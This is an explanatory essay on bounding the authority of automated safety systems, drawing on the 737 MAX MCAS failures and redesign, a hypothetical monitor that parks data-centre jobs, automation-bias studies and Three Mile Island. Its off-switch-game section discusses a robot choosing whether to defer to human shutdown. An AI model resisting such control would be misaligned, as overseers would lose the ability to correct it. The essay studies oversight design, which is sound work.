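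MCAS did not shut down when a sensor gave a false angle of attack. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The electronics could detect a broken circuit, but they passed on the reading from a bent or badly calibrated sensor as valid. The Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018 had a sensor miscalibrated during a repair, so MCAS responded as designed to a high angle of attack, although the aircraft was not at one.

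#### The assumed pilot

Boeing calculated the effect of a false activation using the same delays as the autopilot guidance. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second. If a pilot took one second to recognise the problem and three to react, the stabiliser would move 0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees, which the pilot should have been able to overcome.

Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slower. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic". The version of MCAS that went into service could complete its whole 2.5-degree movement in ten seconds. Boeing's internal records listed about four seconds as a typical response and more than ten as a slow one. A worst-case analysis has to use the slow figure. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing never passed the ten-second result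 to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

The safety assessment also used a probability where it needed a worst case. Boeing had to show that a hazardous MCAS failure was no more likely than 1 in 10 million. To reach that figure, it multiplied the chance of the fault by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly. With that factor, a fault as common as 1 in 10,000 would pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight-test conditions.

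#### Why the countermeasures were too weak

The assumed pilot had to deal with one activation, whereas MCAS could activate repeatedly. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset it. Five seconds later, if the false reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabiliser another full step, regardless of where the stabiliser already was.

The trim switches were also slower than MCAS, moving the stabiliser at 0.2 degrees a second with the flaps up. If a pilot held them for five seconds after each 2.5-degree MCAS activation, they would reverse only 1 degree of it. The stabiliser would be 1.5 degrees out of position after the first correction and 3 degrees after the second. The third activation would drive it to its physical limit, less than a minute after the trouble began.

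On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. A Boeing engineer had foreseen this pattern in June 2016, writing that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but saw no other safety issue.

Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. On the 737 this normally cuts off any automatic trim in the opposite direction, but MCAS bypassed the cutoff because it had to work while the pilot was pulling back. After several activations, the elevator alone could no longer hold the nose up.

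The remaining countermeasure was to cut power to the stabiliser motor with switches on the centre console. This stopped MCAS for good, but it also disabled the electric trim, so the pilots had to trim with a hand-turned wheel. The wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and as the stabiliser moves further out of position. The crew therefore had to trim back electrically before cutting the power, or they could find the wheel too stiff to turn.

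AVweb's *MCAS Certification Flawed* quotes Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight controls engineer, as saying that "nobody should have agreed to giving it unlimited authority". MCAS had a limit on each activation but none on the total across activations.

The countermeasures worked on the flight immediately before the Lion Air crash, when another crew met the same fault, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the problem. It responded to the crash by ordering a revised emergency procedure, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash followed four months later.

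A worst-case limit has to hold even for a slow or confused crew, so one successful recovery does not establish it. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, was concerned that the accident pilots' responses had not matched the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments. It also noted that the FAA's guidance gave no clear direction on how several simultaneous alarms might affect a pilot's response.

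### The redesign as a set of limits

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. It required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. In the formula, this means the harm must stay tolerable even when the response time is very long.

Boeing kept MCAS because the aircraft would not meet the handling rules without it or something comparable. Boeing also kept the 2.5-degree maximum for one activation. The company's three main changes limit how wrong the input can be, how often MCAS can act on it, and how far the stabiliser can move in total.

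MCAS now compares the two angle-of-attack readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light, so one faulty sensor can mislead MCAS by only about that much. Boeing based the threshold on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A much smaller threshold would have shut MCAS down when nothing was wrong.

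This limit does not cover every case. Two sensors could be wrong in the same direction, and if the electronics detect that one sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS continues with the other sensor alone. The FAA considers a further independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and notes that even then MCAS could make only one movement.

MCAS now activates only once per event. The trim switches still pause it, but releasing them no longer resets it, and it can act again only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold. If a sensor sticks at a high reading, MCAS can move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, however long the pilots take to respond. The old design had no such limit, so the situation could get worse with every minute.

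The computer limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total. It compares the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first activated, and if the difference reaches a set value, it automatically disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the value so that the pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the control column alone. The software therefore enforces the requirement that the human's countermeasures exceed the machine's authority. The limit covers cases in which MCAS may activate more than once, either because the angle of attack really does rise and fall several times or because a faulty sensor makes it appear to.

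The review of MCAS also found another failure that a pilot would have had to stop quickly. An extremely unlikely fault in one flight control computer could have caused the stabiliser to run away. Boeing replaced the pilot's response with an automatic one, in which each of the two computers checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation and blocks them after they have disagreed for a total of one second. At the speed of MCAS, the stabiliser would move about 0.27 degrees in that time.

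### A monitor that parks computing jobs

The method also works when the machine has no moving parts. Imagine a monitor that watches the jobs running in a data centre and can park any that it judges dangerous. Each parked job costs $2,000 an hour in lost work. If the monitor is wrong, staff need six hours to notice, investigate and override it. The company can tolerate a loss of $60,000 from one mistake. The number of jobs that the monitor may park at once is then

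A ≤ 60,000 / (2,000 × 6) = 5

A faster override changes the answer:

| Time to override | Jobs the monitor may park at once | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 5 | $60,000 |
| 3 hours | 10 | $60,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 | $60,000 |
| 15 minutes | 120 | $60,000 |

The company could therefore give the monitor six times as much authority, without improving its accuracy, by having someone on call who can release jobs within the hour. Here, more human control permits more machine authority, as long as the faster override is not itself easy to misuse.

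Splitting the six hours into parts helps show where time could be saved. If staff spend four of those hours unaware that anything has stopped, an automatic message to the job's owner would save more time than a faster release procedure.

The table applies only if staff can release all the jobs at once. If the first release takes an hour and each one after that takes ten more minutes, the last of 30 jobs would stay parked for almost six hours. The total loss from n jobs is then $2,000 × (n + n(n − 1)/12), which passes $60,000 at the fifteenth job. The safe number is therefore 14, less than half of what the simple formula gives. Waymo's cars also had to queue for release during San Francisco's power cut.

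A cap on jobs parked at once also has the same loophole as MCAS. If staff release five jobs and the monitor parks them again on the same evidence, the company loses another $60,000. The cap therefore has to apply to the whole incident. At $2,000 per job-hour, $60,000 covers 30 job-hours, so the company could limit the monitor to 30 job-hours per incident and require a person's consent for anything more.

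The calculation must also use the hourly cost of the most expensive job the monitor can park. If stopping that job costs $20,000 an hour, parking it for six hours loses $120,000, even if no other job is parked. The monitor should not be able to park that job without consent unless someone can reverse the decision within three hours.

### Objections to worst-case limits

Ricque, the Safran engineer who debated Chambers about self-driving cars, argued that designers cannot list all the dangerous states of an AI system. Designers can also miss dangerous states in conventional software. The 737 MAX kept the previous 737's angle-of-attack sensors, and the certification process concentrated on what had changed, so it was easy to overlook how the old sensors would interact with the new software.

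Designers can reduce this problem by listing what the machine is able to do, rather than every reason it might do it. The limit on total stabiliser movement works whether the cause is a bent sensor, a programming error or something nobody has thought of. The FAA does not expect the limit ever to be used, because the other changes should prevent the situation, but regards it as extra protection.

The same approach suits learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Even if the data centre's engineers don't know why their monitor would misjudge a job, they can assume that it will park the most expensive jobs it can reach at the worst possible hour, and have a separate, simple program enforce the cap.

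Working out the limit is much easier for a machine with few possible actions. A stabiliser can only tilt one way or the other, so its worst movement is easy to find. An AI agent that can run any program and write to anyone has no short list of worst actions, so its designers would have to restrict its permissions before they could calculate a useful limit. They would still have to consider conditions in the outside world, because the same action can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another.

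A different objection is that a limit based on the worst case can make a machine useless. Koopman and colleagues have raised this problem for the distance that a self-driving car should keep from the car in front. If both cars travel at speed v, the rear car takes t seconds to react, and the cars brake at rates b_rear and b_front, the rear car needs a gap of

v × t + v²/(2 × b_rear) − v²/(2 × b_front)

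At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), with a one-second reaction and equal brakes, the rear car needs a gap of 30 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can slow by only 2 metres per second each second, while the car in front is on dry road and slows by 10, the gap must be 30 + 225 − 45 = 210 metres. If every car kept that distance, a motorway lane would carry about 500 cars an hour, roughly a quarter of what a busy lane carries now. Other drivers would also keep moving into the gap.

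Designers usually let the limit vary with the conditions. If the rear car can establish that the road is dry and that it can slow by at least 7 metres per second each second, the required gap falls to about 49 metres, even if the car in front slows by 10. In aviation, an autopilot can have full authority at cruising altitude and none near the ground, and the size of an MCAS command shrinks as speed rises. But the limit then depends on a measurement that can be wrong. If a car's sensors misread ice as dry asphalt, it will follow much too closely. Designers therefore have to include a false measurement among the credible failures, or keep a looser backup limit that does not rely on the same sensor.

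A cap on wrongful stops also caps protection, and this is the hardest objection to answer. If an attacker takes control of 40 jobs in the data centre, a monitor that may park only five will leave 35 running until a person lets it park more. Boeing faced a similar problem when it found that 0.6 degrees was too little to correct the aircraft's behaviour at low speed.

The limit on a system's authority should be tighter when acting wrongly is worse than failing to act. This strongly favours a tight limit for MCAS. Boeing's hazard analysis classed the loss of MCAS as a "minor" failure and a false activation as "hazardous". Boeing also flew steep test turns with MCAS off, at up to about twice the normal force of gravity, and found no unsafe behaviour. Switching MCAS off whenever the sensors disagree therefore gives up little safety.

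In the chemical reactor, by contrast, a wrongful stop does much less harm than a missed runaway reaction, so it would make little sense to limit how many shutdowns the abort program can order.

For the job monitor, the company must weigh the $60,000 against the damage hijacked jobs could do. If an attack on 30 jobs could cost $5 million before staff respond, the company might accept a wrongful stop of all 30 for six hours, at a cost of $360,000. The company could also give the monitor a milder action for jobs beyond its cap, such as cutting their network connections while they keep computing. If that costs $200 an hour per job instead of $2,000, the same $60,000 would cover isolating 50 jobs for six hours.

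## Why should a human have the last word?

Limiting a machine's authority reduces the harm a wrong decision can do, but it does not correct the decision. A monitor that may park only five computing jobs can still park the wrong five. The main reasons for letting a human overrule a machine are that it may misread its situation, its rules may be faulty, someone has to answer for the result, and the people affected need someone to appeal to. These reasons support different kinds of human power, and all face the objection that people are often bad at overruling machines.

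### A machine in the wrong world

A safety system acts on a model of the world built from its sensor readings and its designers' assumptions. In 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about literal-minded machines, which cannot detect whether their model matches the actual world. Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, argue that this danger grows as machines gain authority. A literal-minded machine takes actions that fit its model even when the model is wrong. Cruise's robotaxi pulled over, which would have suited the side impact it had registered, and MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down, which would have suited the steep angle its sensor reported.

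A safety system's own checks often miss its mistakes because they rely on the same faulty information. Suppose a chemical reactor's thermometer has slipped out of the mixture and is resting against a hot pipe. The software can confirm that the reading is above the limit, that the program ran correctly and that the rule calls for a shutdown. An operator who knows that nobody has started heating the batch can see that the reading must be wrong.

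Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's missile-warning system reported that an American base had launched a missile, and then four more. Its computers rechecked the data and displayed "HIGH RELIABILITY". Stanislav Petrov, the officer watching the system, had orders to report any attack, but he told his superior that the system had malfunctioned. As Weggemans recounts in *Computer says no* (2025), a satellite had mistaken sunlight on high clouds over North Dakota for a launch. Petrov later described his decision as a 50-50 guess, and he was sure only after 23 minutes passed without an explosion.

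Petrov's case shows that a machine can be wrong even after checking itself, and that a person can catch the error. It doesn't show how often people are right when they disagree with a machine, because we remember Petrov for being right. The warning system also had no authority to launch anything, so he was rejecting its advice rather than reversing an action it had taken.

Other people have rejected a machine's output with terrible results. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own wrong judgement instead.

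At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators overrode a safety system that was working. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how emergency pumps started automatically after the normal water supply failed. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

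In this case the people misunderstood the situation, because the automatic system received information that their control panel did not show. The argument that machines are literal-minded therefore favours a human only if that human knows something the machine doesn't. A second machine with different sensors can sometimes provide the same check, just as MCAS now compares readings from two sensors. But designers choose in advance what both machines measure, while a person can also use unplanned information, such as a phone call, a strange smell or the knowledge that a repair crew was at work an hour ago.

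### Faults in the rules

A machine can measure its situation perfectly and still do harm if its specification, the written statement of what it should do, is wrong. For example, a reactor's trip limit may be left over from an old recipe. If the limit is 160°C but the new recipe becomes dangerous at 140°C, a mathematical proof could still confirm that the system always trips at 160°C. Every test would also pass, because the tests check the system against the same wrong limit.

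*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) develops this argument for software that AI models write, defend and test. Any automatic check, however sophisticated, tests a program against some stated property. So if the specification permits a harm or leaves out a case, only someone who knows what the system is for can tell that something is wrong.

Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to fail in the same places. Ghanem expresses this with a standard formula. If b is the chance that a builder makes a mistake in a given situation, and t is the chance that a checker misses it, the average chance that a mistake gets through is

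E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same situations are hard for both the builder and the checker. In an invented example, 90% of situations are clear, and builder and checker each fail in 1% of them. The other 10% are ambiguous, and each fails in half of those. Each has an overall failure rate of 5.9%. If their failures were unrelated, about 0.35% of situations would produce an undetected mistake. In this example 2.5% do, about seven times as many.

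Ghanem cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which AI coding agents wrote 48 programs from one specification. The programs often failed together, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Using different checkers therefore helps, but three programs that follow the same faulty rule will agree on the wrong answer.

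This argument supports giving a human the power to change the rules. Ghanem says it does not require a person to approve each action. In practice, a plant or hospital may also need an override, because people often discover a bad rule through a particular case. Strom's alert delayed drugs for patients who could not wait for a new version of the software.

### Responsibility without power

When a safety system causes harm, some person or organisation has to answer for it. Ghanem argues that this requires someone with real authority over the system, as well as the information, competence and time to use it.

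A person who barely controls a system can still take the blame when it fails. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After the Three Mile Island accident, newspapers focused on the operators' mistakes. The operators had made the accident worse, but designers had given them a misleading control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

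An override can make the assignment of responsibility less fair. If a company gives an operator a button but no time to think and no useful display, it can blame the operator for not pressing it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) compare following a machine without looking at contrary evidence to negligence. They regard following it despite knowing of such evidence as a failure of the duty to exercise judgement. Either charge is reasonable only if the person could have acted differently.

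The responsibility argument rules out giving one person control of the machine and blaming another for what it does. It does not show that the operator must hold the override, because a manufacturer could deny operators any override and accept the responsibility itself.

### Someone to appeal to

When a safety system refuses an action, the people harmed are often not the ones operating it. A patient cannot override a prescribing alert, for example, although the doctor may be able to. The people harmed may have good reasons that the machine cannot record but that a human can listen to. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green makes the related point that fixed rules in government treat people consistently, but officials also need discretion to respond to individual circumstances.

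Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight. A dozen gave people the right to have a human review a decision that a computer had made alone. He considers this weak protection because people have to request the review after the harm has begun, many lack the knowledge or means to do so, and the process can be slow. Delay matters even more with safety systems, since a driver locked out of a car in an emergency cannot wait for a review.

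Appeals also tend to favour the person making them. A driver whose safety system has stopped the car from starting can explain why the trip is urgent, while a pedestrian the driver might hit does not know that a decision is being made. Whoever hears the appeal has to represent those who are absent, which is a reason to choose someone other than the driver.

### How good does the human have to be?

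The value of an override depends on how often the person using it is right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model. A robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. If she always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better if the action could turn out either well or badly, because her choice gives the robot information it lacked.

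The same reasoning applies when a safety system refuses to let a process continue. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that continuing is safe and worth +10, and a 0.4 chance that it is dangerous and worth −20. Refusing is worth 0. Without a human, continuing has an average value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the system is right to refuse.

A person who always judged correctly would let the process continue only when it was safe, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If she instead errs with probability e, whether the danger is real or not, the value of letting her decide is

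6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e

| Chance that she errs (e) | Value of letting her decide |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.43 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 |

The override is worth having only if e is below 6/14, or about 0.43. She can be wrong often and still do some good because most of the refusals in this example are wrongful. The threshold depends on the stakes. If the loss from continuing into a real danger were 200 instead of 20, the value would be 6(1 − e) − 80e, and she could err at most 7% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that if a self-driving car were taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

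In the original off-switch game, the robot chooses whether to accept human control. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. A rational robot there always defers to a better-informed human and never to a worse-informed one. Designers of an ordinary safety system can build in the override regardless of what the system would choose, but they still have to consider whether the human or the system knows more.

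They also have to measure e in contested cases, the only ones where the override matters. Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 refusals, of which 990 are obviously right. She agrees with all of those but gets five of the ten contested ones wrong. Her overall error rate is only 0.5%, but in the contested cases e is 0.5 and she does more harm than good.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not, even though these were the questions where their own judgement was most needed.

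### People are poor overseers

The strongest reply to all of these arguments is that they assume a careful supervisor, whom real people rarely resemble. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to handle whatever they could not automate, including emergencies, which are often the hardest part of the job.

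Operators lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a machine, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a person who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time.

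Watching for rare faults is nearly impossible. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a human, it is unclear how the human can tell which of those decisions are wrong.

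Bainbridge recommended that operators get regular hands-on control or simulator practice, not that companies remove them. She thought the most reliable automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. She favoured automatic shutdown where shutting down was simple and cheap.

An overseer can fail by leaving a wrongful refusal in place or by overriding a justified one, and the two have different effects. Let m be the share of wrongful refusals that she leaves in place and w the share of justified refusals that she overrides. In the earlier example, the value of letting her decide becomes

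6(1 − m) − 8w

If she always defers to the machine, m is 1 and w is 0, so the value is 0, the same as having no override. She can make things worse than the machine alone only by overriding refusals that were right.

#### Deferring when the machine is wrong

Recent experiments have found that people defer heavily to chatbots. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people in three experiments. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either correct or wrong answers. In one experiment, with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

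If people treated refusals the same way, m would be 0.798 and w would be 0.073. The value of the override would be about 0.6, roughly a tenth of the 6 a perfect judge would achieve. This is only an illustration, since the puzzles were designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer and nothing serious depended on the result.

Trained professionals also defer to automated advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the patients. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. If the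 whole difference came from the three altered cases, the wrong advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced group fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even the most experienced group fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

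Training and incentives may also help. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 US military cadets at West Point to identify aircraft, then gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. The cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. Their training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it. Both groups were recorded as rejecting correct advice about 45% of the time, though this figure probably includes many people who kept an answer that was already right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, immediate feedback and a small payment for correct answers raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%.

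A supervisor of a real safety system rarely gets that kind of feedback. If she upholds a refusal, she may never learn whether continuing would have been safe. The design of the override also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort.

#### Overriding when the machine is right

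Green's review found evidence of both failures. Of the 41 documents he reviewed, 20 restricted decisions that computers make alone, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that the research supports none of these approaches, because people struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad. London police officers, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

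Judges in Kentucky showed the opposite tendency. From 2011 a state law required them to consult a tool that estimated whether a defendant would flee or reoffend before trial. Weggemans reports that following the tool would have meant releasing 90% of defendants without money bail, but the judges released defendants this way in less than a third of cases. They were also more likely to override the tool to impose harsher conditions on black defendants than on similar white ones. The judges may have worried more about crime than the tool's designers did, so the low release rate alone does not prove them wrong, but the racial difference is much harder to defend.

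Human oversight does sometimes work, and Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. His evidence also comes mainly from courts, policing and welfare, where the right answer is often disputed or takes months to emerge. An operator who can check a reactor's thermometer in person has an easier task.

Green also objects that human oversight creates a false sense of security, which encourages governments to adopt flawed algorithms. The same false sense of security can lead a designer to give a machine too much authority. For example, a designer may let a monitor park 30 jobs because staff can release them within an hour. If the staff usually assume that the monitor is right, the jobs will stay parked for much longer.

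### Some human, but not any human

Despite the evidence against human overseers, some human must be able to overrule a safety system, because it can meet conditions it was not designed for or follow a bad rule, and its own checks may not reveal either problem. That person may be far from the controls, and may act by changing a rule or withdrawing the machine from service. This does not justify giving every operator an override, and in some situations the machine should prevail over the person at the controls.

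Even a capable person can lose the independence that makes an override useful. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the machine's output before forming a view starts to make the same mistakes as the machine. He recommends that reviewers record their own judgement first and regularly practise without the machine's help. A supervisor of refusals could look at the raw readings and decide whether the process is safe before learning what triggered the stop.

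Green wants government agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A company could apply the same standard to its safety systems by giving prospective supervisors a set of contested refusals, some justified and some not, and measuring how often they override the justified ones and uphold the others. In the example with a threshold of 0.43, even a senior supervisor who errs on half of these refusals should not hold the override.

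## When should a person not be allowed to override?

The person at the controls sometimes misunderstands the situation and has only seconds to realize it. An override then mostly lets them act on their mistake. Designers in several industries have therefore built hard protections, which the person cannot override, but engineers still disagree about where these belong.

### Warning, resisting and blocking

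In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (2012), Inagaki and Sheridan modelled the benefits and drawbacks of a car's safety system blocking the driver instead of warning them. They thought that whether the human should have final authority depended on the circumstances, because people have limited attention and need time to react. Designers of automation commonly held that the human must have final authority.

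Drivers make two kinds of mistake. They may fail to do something necessary, such as braking when the car in front slows sharply, or they may do something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is coming up from behind. For the lane change, the model has three steps:

1. The computer watches for signs that the driver is about to change lanes, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror.
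2. If it detects a lane change, it checks whether the next lane is safe.
3. If it judges the lane unsafe, it warns the driver, stiffens the steering wheel (soft protection) or ignores the driver's steering for a while (hard protection).

The computer can be wrong at either of the first two steps. Let *d* be the probability that it detects a lane change the driver really is about to make, *u* the probability that it recognises a real danger, and *f* the probability that it sees danger in a safe lane. Let *w* be the share of drivers who give up the lane change after a warning, and *s* the share who give it up when the wheel stiffens. If the computer's two kinds of error are independent, the probability of preventing an accident when the lane is unsafe is

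warning: d × u × w

soft protection: d × u × s

hard protection: d × u

The probability of wrongly opposing a safe lane change is the same for all three, d × f.

Hard protection always prevents at least as many accidents as the others, because *w* and *s* cannot exceed 1. It prevents *d* × *u* × (1 − *s*) more accidents than soft protection, which are those of drivers who would have forced their way into danger.

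Suppose drivers attempt 10,000 lane changes, of which 100 are unsafe and would end in an accident. The computer detects a lane change with probability 0.95, recognises danger with probability 0.98 and wrongly sees danger with probability 0.05. Half of drivers heed a warning and 70% yield to a stiff wheel. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Accidents prevented (out of 100) | Safe changes wrongly opposed (out of 9,900) | What a wrongly opposed driver can do |
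|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 47 | 470 | Ignore it |
| Soft protection | 65 | 470 | Push harder on the wheel |
| Hard protection | 93 | 470 | Wait |

Hard protection prevents 28 more accidents than soft protection, but it also blocks 470 drivers from making a safe lane change. Most lose a few seconds. A few may be swerving around an obstacle, and blocking them could cause a crash. If more than about 1 in 17 of the wrongly blocked lane changes were emergency swerves that soft protection would have allowed, hard protection would cause more accidents than it prevented. Such swerves are surely much rarer than that in ordinary traffic, so hard protection is safer in this example.

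The margin depends heavily on how often drivers make the mistake. If only 10 of the 10,000 lane changes were unsafe, hard protection would prevent about three more accidents than soft protection, while the number of wrongful blocks would barely change. The break-even point would then be about 1 in 170. Reducing *f* would help, but Inagaki and Sheridan doubt this is easy. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold suits drivers who differ in skill and in what they consider risky.

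Automatic braking prevents more accidents than a warning, which works only if the driver reacts in time. It also does more harm when it is wrong, since a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The computer could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more information, and it can wait longer before braking than before issuing a warning, because a warning must leave the driver time to respond.

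An override adds little during emergency braking. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) points out that such braking lasts a few seconds. In that time the driver would have to notice the system doing something unexpected, judge that it was wrong, decide to intervene and do so.

### What drivers accept

Inagaki and two colleagues compared warnings with automatic action in a driving simulator. Drivers accepted automatic braking, but they did not fully accept a system that blocked unsafe lane changes, although it prevented accidents that warnings did not. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so wrongful blocks cannot explain the drivers' reluctance. A real system would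 block some safe lane changes, so drivers would probably accept it even less.

Designers may respond by choosing soft protection, which drivers sometimes prefer even though it stops fewer errors. Japan's government-backed Advanced Safety Vehicle project adopted a guideline that drivers should be able to override an assistance system while it is acting. Japanese regulators also worried that drivers would stop paying attention if the car performed every safety action for them, so manufacturers built automatic braking to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid it. Inagaki thinks this concern is weaker for systems that act only in emergencies, because drivers rarely see them work and gain little by relaxing for the two or three seconds before a crash.

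### A confident mistake

At Three Mile Island, operators who misread the water level overrode emergency pumps that were working properly. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that, about two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute (about 3,800 litres) to less than 100. The commission concluded that if they had left the flow alone, the reactor core would have escaped damage even with a relief valve stuck open.

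Soft protection would probably not have stopped the operators. They had been trained to keep the cooling system from filling up completely, and they believed it was about to. A light on the control panel seemed to confirm that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the closing signal had been sent. Because the operators thought they were preventing damage, they had every reason to bypass a switch guard or a confirmation step. In the lane-changing model, this corresponds to *s* close to zero.

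Others had foreseen the mistake. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps because the water level was rising. Nothing serious happened, because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer later wrote in an internal memo that at full power the core might well have been uncovered. A regulator and an engineer at another power company raised similar concerns, but nobody passed the correct instructions on to other plants.

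This history supports hard protection, because designers could have identified the exact action to block. It also suggests that a page of clear instructions might have been enough. But operators would have had to follow those instructions in a confusing control room, where more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. A block on the pump controls would not have depended on anyone reading the situation correctly.

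### Protection that runs to completion

Nuclear guidance limits what operators can do to a protective action once it has begun. The IAEA's guide to instruments and controls recommends that the action run to completion even if the condition that triggered it clears, so a reading that dips briefly back below the limit can't end the protection early. After a reset, the equipment should return to normal only if an operator deliberately returns it.

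The guide also advises designing new plants to stay within their limits for the first 30 minutes of an accident without operator action. At Three Mile Island, the operators intervened within the first five minutes.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (1973) had already applied the completion rule to protection that operators start by hand before that accident. The rule did not prevent the accident because the pumps started as they should, but the operators then throttled them. Requiring an action to finish gives little protection if people can undo its effect a moment later.

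*Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft revision of the same guide by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), allows an exception. An operator may interrupt the sequence when a procedure calls for it, for example after verifying that the system started for no reason.

A completion rule is safe only if a false activation does little harm. The IAEA recommends that a false activation not put the plant in an unsafe condition. MCAS would not have met this standard, because its false activation endangered the aircraft. The IAEA also lists lesser harms, including worn equipment, lost production and operators who lose confidence in the system and later disregard a real signal.

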